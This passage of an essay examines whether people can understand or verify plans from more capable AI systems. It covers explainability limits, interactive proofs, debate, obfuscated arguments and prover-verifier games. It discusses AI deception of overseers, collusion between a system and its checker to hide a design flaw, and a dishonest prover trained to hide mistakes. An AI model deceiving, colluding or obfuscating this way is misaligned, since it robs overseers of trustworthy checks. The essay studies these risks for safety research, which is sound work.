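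He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and none of them could fully understand physical reality. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has been true in all n cases so far, the probability that it will be true in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a billion species this is about 0.999999999, so by this argument humans almost certainly cannot fully understand reality either. But this assumes humans are one more case of the same kind, although we are the only species known to have developed science. Anyone who thinks that language and science made a decisive difference will reject the calculation.

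The point about finite sequences is more persuasive, but it may not separate people from machines. A system running on an ordinary digital computer also works with finite sequences of symbols, and any explanation it printed would be one. Wolpert also suggests, more relevantly here, that humans may lack some mental tool, as basic as asking questions, that a more capable mind would have. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot answer questions about physics or even conceive of a question.

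### Humans who serve ants

People who want to direct a more capable system have a further problem if it can think of options that they cannot. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he writes seven short fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants and are supposed to do what the ants want, as the ants themselves would conceive of it.

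In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters but never study the world, so they have no idea what to do when the ants begin to die of a disease. In the second, killing an anteater near the colony gives humans deep satisfaction, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In another memoir, humans may take only actions that the ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from the nest, but they may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

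The last memoir describes a council that tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that could comprehend such possibilities would have to be very different from real ones.

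The fourth memoir comes closest to the water committee's situation. In it, humans may give the ants information but may not act for them. They can tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus. A system that only explained its plans might likewise be unable to help people with the problems they most needed to solve.

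All of this assumes that the gap between people and the system would be as wide as that between ants and people. Conitzer considers that AI might not get much further than a talented person could follow after a lifetime of study, so people could still usefully take part in decisions. He doubts this, partly because physicists have made little progress in a century towards an intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But on Vlerick and Boudry's account, this lack of progress is evidence only of psychological closure.

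Unlike ants, people can ask for results they do not know how to achieve, such as clean water. This ability gives them much more control, but it protects them less well against harms they have no concept of, because they would not know to forbid such harms.

### Whether anything could count as evidence

Closure is hard to prove without examples. McGinn (1993) accepts that his hypothesis can't be demonstrated in the way people would normally demand, and he asks readers only to respect it. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that closure is an intuition and not properly an argument, so critics have no premises to attack. That seems too harsh, since McGinn's 1989 paper does have premises, including a doubtful one about what we can infer from physical evidence.

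The lack of examples is not evidence against closure either. Blog of the APA's *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (2017) points out that facts we cannot think or state might be all around us. Hofweber (2018), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, argues that the facts we can represent probably form a "sub-algebra" of all the facts. A sub-algebra is a part of a larger system that one cannot leave by combining its members in the usual ways. For example, someone who knew only even numbers could add them forever without reaching an odd one. Similarly, a person could keep joining thoughts with "and", "or" and "not" without ever discovering that a whole class of thoughts was missing. Hofweber concludes that we should be humble about metaphysics, but that this gives us no reason for humility in ordinary inquiry, which seems to include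 questions such as why algae grow in a reservoir.

Wolpert suggests that we could ask our successors, including future AI systems, whether there are things we cannot conceive. We would need some way to judge the answer without grasping the missing idea ourselves. Vlerick retells another philosopher's example that may help, in which a colour-blind man learns from his wife which objects are red. He cannot see the difference, but he could check that it is real by asking several people to sort the same objects separately and seeing whether they agree.

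A similar test might work for theories. Suppose several independently built systems could teach one another a theory and use it to make successful predictions, while people who had studied it for decades could not apply it to a new case. That would be some evidence that the people lacked a concept they needed. It would not prove that they could never form the concept, because a better teacher might still succeed, or a later generation might grow up with ideas that make the theory easy to learn.

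## The view that the barrier is missing knowledge and sheer length

Even without cognitive closure, people can fail to understand a plan because they lack facts that they could learn or because the explanation is too long to get through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates the first problem in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on Arbital, a website he helped to found. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might think of bringing in cold water from a river. But if someone showed them a drawing of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work.

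### What the air conditioner shows

Yudkowsky calls the gap between the two centuries strong uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable if its best strategies depend on facts we do not know, so that even if we saw a strategy in full, we would not expect it to succeed unless someone told us those facts.

This differs from Vingean unpredictability, the idea, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that you cannot predict every decision of an agent smarter than you. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you could play at least as well by making those moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns this into a proof by contradiction. Anyone who could predict all the decisions of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as it is, but by definition no person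 is.

The proof only rules out exact prediction in advance. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and *Vingean uncertainty* points out that people can be more confident about the outcome of such a program's moves than about the moves themselves. People may also understand a move once they have seen it. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a program that explains its queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. An opponent who did not foresee this can still see why it works using only the rules of chess, whereas a medieval builder with a drawing of an air conditioner would need to learn new rules to understand it.

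The builder would have to learn roughly four things. A gas gets hotter when compressed and colder when it expands. A liquid takes in heat as it evaporates and releases it as it condenses. Heat flows by itself only from hotter things to colder ones, so moving it the other way takes work. And an electric current can turn a motor, which does that work. He could then follow the machine through its cycle. The motor compresses a vapour until it is hotter than the air outside, so the vapour loses heat outdoors and condenses. The liquid passes through a narrow valve, its pressure drops, and it evaporates at a temperature below the room's, taking heat from the air indoors. Then the vapour returns to the compressor.

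The builder would already know some of this, since anyone who has stood in the wind in wet clothes has felt evaporation take heat away. In 1926 C. U. Carpenter, who managed a refrigerator business, told readers of a trade paper that they knew every law behind electric refrigeration from daily life. In the part of his article reprinted by ACHR News, he compares heat to water running down a hill and asks what happens to a bowl of soup in a box with a chunk of ice. Carpenter had a commercial interest in making refrigeration sound simple, and his readers had at least heard of electric motors, so the builder would need a longer course. But the example shows only that he could not understand the machine without teaching, and it gives no reason to think he could not finish the course.

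Yudkowsky leaves open whether there are also useful fields that humans could never understand, just as a chimpanzee could never understand an air conditioner. The builder and the chimpanzee might look equally puzzled at first, and only trying to teach them would show which of them could learn.

How often we are in the builder's position depends on how much relevant science we are missing. Yampolskiy quotes the main arguments on each side. Some subjects, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly known, and people have often discovered surprising ways to exploit them. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century technology, and it is hard to see why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of nature. On the other side, we know some subjects so well that we can rule things out. For example, chemists can say with confidence that no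 intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. A weaker argument uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. If faster-than-light travel were possible, the absence of visitors would be even more puzzling, so their absence is some evidence that it is impossible.

The water committee may find few surprises in the reservoir's chemistry, but farmers could respond to the payments in many ways it doesn't expect.

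In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky applies the air conditioner example to psychology. Optical illusions and hypnosis show that the brain has odd weaknesses, and a superintelligence might exploit others that nobody has discovered. Its victims would not understand why the strategy worked even if they saw it. That may be right, but a system that honestly explained its plans would teach people the missing facts, which an opponent has no reason to do.

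### Results with no short explanation

Even with an honest teacher, some explanations may be too long for anyone to finish. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. A swinging pendulum is reducible, because a formula gives its position an hour from now without our having to trace every swing.

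Wolfram's best-known example of irreducibility is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule for making the next row. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both it and its right neighbour were white. It also becomes black if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. The first row has a single black cell. If someone asks why a particular cell in the millionth row is black, there may be no better answer than to work through the million rows.

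The descriptive complexity K(g) of a function g, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes g(x) for every input x. The millionth row of cells has a short description (the rule, the starting cell and the number 1,000,000), but producing it takes a long calculation. A record of a million coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than the record itself.

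A plan could have either problem. The committee might receive a few physical laws and some measurements, but need an enormous simulation to work out from them that the maize in one valley matters. Or it might receive thousands of separate facts about the valleys that no general principle connects.

Wolfram also argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning regularities that let people predict some of its behavior without working through every step. He thinks scientific progress largely consists of finding more of them. Yampolskiy mentions that the researchers Israeli and Goldenfeld found irreducible physical processes that become predictable when one ignores small-scale details. A hydrologist, for example, can predict when a lake will settle into layers without tracking individual water molecules.

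A larger mind might use more of these pockets than people can. Wolfram notes that human languages typically have about 30,000 common words, and that adults can hold perhaps five to seven items in working memory. Current neural networks can contain millions of what he calls "emergent concepts", most of which have no name in any human language. Describing them precisely might take many more words or a richer kind of language. He leaves open whether a much bigger brain would look to us like irreducible computation, or whether we could still talk meaningfully about what it does.

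### Yampolskiy's dilemma

Yampolskiy argues that an explanation of a complex system's decision must be either too long to comprehend or inaccurate. He imagines a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and the network's weights, which determine how much each fact counts. Few applicants would learn anything from it. A short explanation might mention only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different.

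He supports this with a counting argument. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. In general, there are 2ᴺ strings of length N and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. If we encode decisions as strings, some of them will have no shorter equivalent.

The argument proves that incompressible decisions are possible, but not that the plans people want are among them. A system looking for a way to clean a reservoir does not choose its plan at random. Raw data about nature has also turned out to be more compressible than it looks. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations to three laws (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026, *Why We Care About Understanding*).

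Yampolskiy also requires an explanation to be "100% accurate", a standard that people's own explanations hardly ever meet. His mortgage example is about how a system reached its decision, while the committee mainly wants to know why the plan will work. These two explanations can differ greatly in length. A mathematician may go through years of false starts and hunches that she could never fully describe before finding a proof that fits on one page.

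*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a more exact version of the dilemma. Let f be the function a system computes and g a simpler function offered as an explanation, so that K(g) < K(f). If g matched f on every input, they would be the same function and have the same complexity, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some input. Rao also shows that, for a broad class of smooth functions, the complexity an explanation needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. To see why this might happen, suppose an explanation divides each input into ten ranges and treats every combination separately. Three inputs give 1,000 combinations, and a hundred inputs give 10¹⁰⁰.

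However, an explanation can be wrong in some cases and still be accurate in all the cases that matter to its reader. Rao shows that an explanation of a limited region of a system can be much simpler than one of the whole system and still be accurate within that region. A refused applicant may only need to know that the lender would have accepted her with another £5,000 of income, which can be exactly true for her and false for most other people. Likewise, the committee has only one reservoir, so its explanation can ignore every other lake. But an unusual drought might create conditions in which that explanation no longer holds.

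Shortness is also an imperfect measure of how easy something is to understand. In 1917 Jean Nicod reduced the logic built from the Sheffer stroke (↑) to a single axiom, but Queloz and Beckmann point out that "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and that other ordinary statements become much longer.

### Steps small enough for a person

An explanation can be long and still consist of easy steps. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) uses this idea to define what a mind can understand. A person can get from idea s to idea s′ if there is a chain s = s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ = s′ in which no step's complexity exceeds B, the most the person can process at once. Li argues that if a superintelligence's strategy is irreducible, no such chain exists for humans, so they could see that the strategy succeeds but never learn why.

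Li treats B as a physical constant of the thinker. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature. An explanation of several hundred pages contains perhaps ten million bits, so by this measure the committee could absorb all of it in a single step. The practical limit must therefore be psychological, and it is less fixed than Li assumes. The complexity of a step depends on what the reader already knows, so teaching can make the same step smaller.

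Li's definition also places no limit on n, the number of steps. A reader who took one step a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to follow a million steps, and more than eight million years to follow a trillion. The definition would still count both chains as routes to understanding.

The claim about irreducible strategies has a further difficulty. Any digital computation can be broken into tiny steps, like those of the clerk who does a language model's arithmetic by hand, so in one sense a chain of steps always exists. But Li needs the steps to mean something to the reader, and limiting their size cannot guarantee that.

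### Asking for a plan with a short explanation

Some people doubt that superhuman plans will be complicated at all. Early chess programs that beat grandmasters valued the pieces roughly as people had since the eighteenth century, and they often played moves that looked ugly or stupid. They won because they calculated better. Others reply that the ugly moves came from those programs' weaknesses, and that AlphaZero's games are often beautiful.

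There is also a practical reason to expect simple plans. A plan with 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time if any failure ruins it. A good planner will usually prefer fewer steps, or steps that people can correct later. But a simple plan may have a complicated justification. Paying farmers in one valley to stop growing maize is simple, but the reasons for it might fill several hundred pages, and the plan might look stupid to anyone who had not read them.

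The committee could instead ask the system for the best plan that has a short explanation. If V(p) is the value of a plan p and L(p) is the length of its shortest adequate explanation, the system would look for the plan with the highest V(p) for which L(p) ≤ k, where k might be twenty pages. This plan may be less valuable than the best plan overall, but the difference may be close to zero when several plans are almost equally good.

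Queloz and Beckmann describe a similar trade-off in how minds and machines model the world. They add a weight, λ, to the measure that Wilkenfeld uses. It multiplies the length of the hypothesis, so a higher λ means a stronger preference for simple models. People have to show others what they know and teach it, which favours simple principles. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions does not face that pressure, and tends towards what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. If they are right, developers could make systems easier to understand by changing what they reward.

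Using only methods that people can understand is a bigger handicap in some puzzles and games than in others. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50. The cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths attributes such methods to our limited computing power, which makes us divide problems into subgoals, such as completing one side first. These methods take about 30 extra moves but still solve the cube. In one of the inexplicable chess endgames, however, the forced win takes 262 moves, and a player who insisted on understanding every move might have to accept a draw.

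Yampolskiy says we should discourage limiting systems to explainable decisions, because a system limited in this way does not make the best decisions, which may affect safety. But he also warns that people who get used to accepting answers without explanations would not notice if the answers became wrong or manipulative. That risk seems a good reason to accept a somewhat worse plan. Rao argues that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. Asking for explicable plans gives up unrestricted capabilities.

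A stronger claim is that the restriction would remove most of what makes advanced systems useful. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that if people could fully explain a large language model, they could write down its behaviour as a set of readable rules. That would be an expert system, an older kind of program built from hand-written rules, and expert systems are weaker than language models. The paper concludes that the valuable abilities must lie in the part that no one can write as rules. This does not follow, because there might be a better set of rules than any that people have written so far. Even if the conclusion is true, it applies to a model's abilities rather than to each of its outputs, so a system might produce plans that are easy to explain even if no one can explain how it finds them.

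Yudkowsky makes the most serious objection. He argues that a plan we could not have made ourselves will depend on facts we do not know, so we cannot work out all its effects from what we already know. If we could fully understand every effect of an AI's actions beforehand, he says, the AI would be "much weaker than humans in that domain". This seems too strong as a claim about understanding. The builder could not have invented the air conditioner, but once he had learned the physics he could understand why it cools a room. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing if the system might be deceiving us, because the builder would then have to wonder whether the physics was true and what his teacher had left out. It is also hard to foresee every effect of a plan, even when we understand how it achieves its main purpose.

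The committee could ask for several plans, with explanations of different lengths, and compare their expected results. If the plan with a ten-page explanation would close the reservoir for only one week more each summer than the best plan, most members would probably choose the ten-page one. If it would keep the reservoir closed until August, they would have a stronger reason to consider a plan they could not understand, provided they had another way to tell whether it would work.

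## The view that people need only check a plan, not understand it

The water committee may be able to tell that a plan will work without seeing why. Many answers are far easier to check than to find. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but anyone can check a finished grid. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. Whoever runs that check learns that the pair is right, but not how anyone found it.

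Unlike a finished sudoku, a plan for a reservoir doesn't contain everything needed to check it, so the committee would have to question the system that proposed it, which knows far more than they do.

### How a weak checker can trust a strong prover

Computer scientists study this situation with interactive proofs, in which a prover of unlimited ability tries to convince a checker who has little computing power and no reason to trust it. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a famous example in 1986 about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, but no relabelling turns one into the other. This is easy to see with six points, but with many thousands,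 a weak checker may have no practical way to tell whether two graphs are the same.

Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs, A and B, differ in more than their labels. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels at random, shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, the prover can work out the answer every time. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore has a (1/2)²⁰ chance of passing 20 rounds, which is less than one in a million.

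The checker ends up convinced that there is a difference but doesn't know what it is, because the prover never mentions triangles or hexagons. The colour-blind man in Vlerick's example could test his wife in the same way. He would hold a red ball and a green ball behind his back, swap them or not, then show them to her again and ask whether he had swapped them. After twenty correct answers he would have to accept that the balls differ in some way he can't see.

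Interactive proofs can settle much harder questions than this. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that an interactive proof can settle, with a small chance of error, when the checker's working time is at most polynomial in the length n of the question, such as n³. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether a given player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Answering it directly could take longer than the age of the universe, but a checker with a powerful prover could get a reliable answer in a reasonable time.

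The proof turns the question into a claim about an enormous sum. Suppose the prover says that a polynomial g in 100 variables adds up to S over every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables. That sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰, far too many for the checker to add. The checker instead asks for the polynomial in the first variable that is left after summing over the other 99, and confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to S. If S is wrong, any polynomial that passes this check must be wrong too. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, so the checker picks a random value for the first variable from about a billion possibilities (doing all the arithmetic modulo a prime of that size) and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there. They repeat this for each variable. After 100 rounds every variable has a value, and the checker calculates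 g once at those values and compares the result with the prover's final claim. If d is 10, a false claim escapes detection with probability at most 10/10⁹ in any one round and at most one in a million over all 100.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved that debate, in which two systems defend opposite answers in front of a judge, lets a judge with polynomial time settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. A judge who only reads one side's written proof can settle just the questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Suppose the systems disagree about the total of 1,048,576 flow readings from a reservoir. The first debater states the total, then splits the readings into halves and states a total for each. The second picks the half it thinks is wrong, and the first has to split that half. After 20 splits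 they are arguing about a single reading, which the judge can look up. If the original total was false, at least one half was false at every split, so an honest opponent could always pick a false half until only a false reading was left.

These theorems assume that the question is exact enough for a computer to settle in principle. Mathematical claims often are, which is why a program such as Lean can check a formal proof, but "Will this plan clean the reservoir without ruining the farmers?" is not. The theorems also assume that the prover or debaters can find the best moves, but even a far more capable system might be unable to do so for the hardest questions in PSPACE. In a debate, the judge must get the last small step right every time.

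### Whether people can check real plans

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky denies that checking could make the most important plans safe. These are plans for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone from later destroying the world with AI. He thinks people cannot foresee every effect of a plan they could not have made, so he concludes that no output is both "humanly checkable" and enough to save the world. He adds that the plan would take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand.

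The argument does not fully support this conclusion. People can often test a fact that they could not have discovered. Yudkowsky's medieval builder, for example, could switch on an air conditioner and feel the cold air. But he could not test a plan this way if it allowed only one attempt, and Yudkowsky is mainly worried about such plans.

Christiano replied that in almost every field of research and development, judging work is much easier than producing it. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it. Someone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works, even if they could not build one.

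Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to this belief. He says that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his chair or refrigerator, he would usually find that it was making his life worse in a way he hadn't noticed. A person at a badly arranged desk tilts their head to see the screen without thinking about it, and hours later has a sore neck without knowing why. Buyers check the properties they think of, so manufacturers have little reason to improve the others.

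He and Christiano have argued about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow some of the room's air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from elsewhere to replace it, but a buyer standing in front of the machine notices only the cool breeze. The water committee could make a similar mistake by checking the algae, the cost and the farmers' contracts without asking how lowering the reservoir each March would affect wells further down the valley.

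Some readers of Wentworth's essay objected that it is still easier to tell that a chair is comfortable than to make one. That is true, and it is why buying chairs from others makes sense, but Wentworth's claim is about safety. He accepts that many important properties are easy to check, and argues that people cannot safely hand over the work if their survival depends on even one that isn't. Another reader pointed out that some checks take decades, as with hydrogenated vegetable oil, which looked like a good idea until people had been making and selling it for a long time.

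Wentworth also gives a mathematical counterexample. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Wentworth suspects that people believe checking is easy because they are thinking of NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition.

Christiano answers that nobody has to judge every possible program. If people can't tell whether a program stops, they can send it back and ask for one where it's obvious. The committee could do the same with a plan, and this seems the right answer when the author is trying to help. An author who wants to deceive the committee will look for a plan that seems obviously safe and isn't. Even an honest mistake can survive inspection for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for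 any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

Christiano would deal with hidden flaws by applying the same principle again. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming it is usually easy once someone points it out, and a critic who is not believed can prove the hole exists by using it to break in. The AI researcher Jan Leike makes a similar argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs when they read code, but they can judge much more easily whether a possible bug is real if a second model points to it.

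Wentworth doubts that people would always recognise a correct criticism. Juries are notoriously unreliable, he says, so there must be cases in which one lawyer exposes a flaw in the other's argument and the jurors fail to see it. If such cases were common, we would mostly not notice them. Christiano responds that, in fields where the truth eventually comes out, we could look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. Researchers could then measure much of what is in dispute, at least for systems not far above human ability.

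Using one system to criticise another also depends on the two not cooperating. *AGI Ruin* warns that sufficiently advanced systems might strike a deal. A system designing a machine could hide something in the design that benefits both itself and its checker, and people would see only that the design had passed.

### How well experts judge proposals

In most of Christiano's examples, people judge finished work, but the committee would have to judge a plan before anyone had tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experts and AI models do this for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each prompt, four of the researchers rated the proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements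 in pairs.

Baig and colleagues measured how often, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, the researchers in the other pair preferred it too. Before any discussion they agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only judgements in which the first researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose to 68 per cent. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

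For the final test they kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and they included pairs of proposals written for different prompts. This left 92 pairs, with human agreement estimated at 77 per cent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time, and the others did not clearly beat chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs from different prompts, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same prompt right.

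The figure of 77 per cent measures how often experts agree on the clearest cases, and nobody carried out the proposals to see whose judgement was right. Working alone, the researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. A commenter on the forum announcement of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Experts with a month and a laboratory might agree much more. Still, if people who work in a field can barely agree on short proposals after a first reading, the committee should not expect to judge several hundred pages by reading them.

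Models do better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported back, and the model then decided what to try next. The best model, Opus 5.5, could match the best human attempt using less than half as much computing for its experiments (the estimated advantage was 2.3 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 was not among the models in TASTE, so the two results cannot be compared directly. But they fit the idea that feedback helps more than careful reading, and the committee might learn more from one summer's trial in a small lake than from weeks of comparing documents.

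### Breaking an argument into parts

Someone who can't judge a whole plan may still be able to judge small pieces of it, an approach researchers call factored cognition. Wentworth describes HCH, an extreme version that Christiano proposed. A person does a little work on a question and passes smaller questions to several AI helpers, each of which does the same, until the questions are small enough to answer immediately. If everyone asks ten questions, the sixth level down has a million questions, and nobody in the tree has to understand the whole. Wentworth objects that the person at the top may not know what to ask. A committee that never thinks of the wells, for example, will not create a branch about them.

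Debate needs far less work, because the judge follows only the disputed part of the argument. Julian Michael and colleagues tested it with human debaters in 2023. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a short story they could not read. Two debaters who had the story each argued for one answer and could show the judge quotations. Judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they instead talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw neither the story nor a debate.

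In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a real controversy by asking people to judge claims about Covid-19. Those who read a debate between two AI advisers were about 10 per cent more accurate than those who heard from only one adviser. The gain was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs and 5 per cent for sceptics.

These results are encouraging, but the judges in the story experiments could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models to judge stronger ones. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. The committee will face gaps in both information and ability.

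Debate also relies on the honest side finding the mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how this can fail, and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can present an argument with so many steps that neither side knows which one is wrong.

Cook's large numbers provide an example. Suppose N is the product of two different large primes, and a dishonest debater says that N is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false. A quick mathematical test can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which. If she could always identify the right range, she could divide it into 1,000 smaller ranges, repeat the process and soon find the factor,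 but factoring a number this large is practically impossible.

A judge who checks ten of the 1,000 steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flawed one, even if every check is perfect. To have a 95 per cent chance, the judge would have to check 950. In this example, the honest debater can still win by pointing to the quick test. An argument about maize and algae may have no such shortcut, and a flawed argument would then look the same to the judge as one with 1,000 sound steps.

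Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then has to challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

In the example, an honest estimator can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. The expected number of flaws is therefore one (1,000 × 0.001 = 1), which is enough to reject the conclusion without finding the flaw. The dishonest prover now has the harder task, because it doesn't know where the factor is either and so can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

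Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that an honest debater can win in this way without needing much more computing power than its opponent. But the guarantee requires true claims to have stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold if the probabilities of their parts change slightly. A conclusion supported by ten separate field trials may be stable, since it would still be likely if each trial were slightly less reliable. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right is not stable, because tiny doubts about the steps add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. So the protocol protects people from long, fragile arguments partly by giving up on some that are correct. That may be a good trade-off for a water committee, since it would be unwise to rely on such a plan anyway.

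### Training systems to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a system to give answers that a weaker one can check. In a prover-verifier game, a large model called the prover writes solutions, and a smaller verifier estimates the probability that each is correct. The prover has to write convincing solutions, sometimes with the right answer and sometimes with a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, the prover learns from which solutions the verifier accepted, and the process repeats.

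*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) states the aim as two conditions. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution z to a problem x. Completeness requires v = 1 whenever the prover's own solution is correct. Soundness requires v = 0 for every incorrect solution, including ones the prover has never written. Training can only approximate soundness, because the verifier is trained on the tricks the prover has found so far, and a far more capable system might find others.

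Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried this on school mathematics problems in 2024. As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the honest prover's solutions but worse at checking those of the dishonest prover, which had learned to hide its mistakes. The model trained to be checkable solved about 60 per cent of the problems, while one trained only to be correct solved about 80 per cent, a gap the researchers called the legibility tax.

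Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0 per cent right and the solver with the translator got 56.9 per cent. A single model trained in a similar way to Kirchner's got 22.3 per cent. The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. They suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, so dividing the work may not explain the whole difference.

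A translator is called faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. Matching answers is a much weaker standard than giving a faithful explanation, which states the considerations that produced the answer. The translator may have reached the same answer by entirely different reasoning. That does no harm in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It is riskier with a plan for a reservoir, since the solver might have chosen a step for a reason that the translator leaves out, such as its effect on wells.

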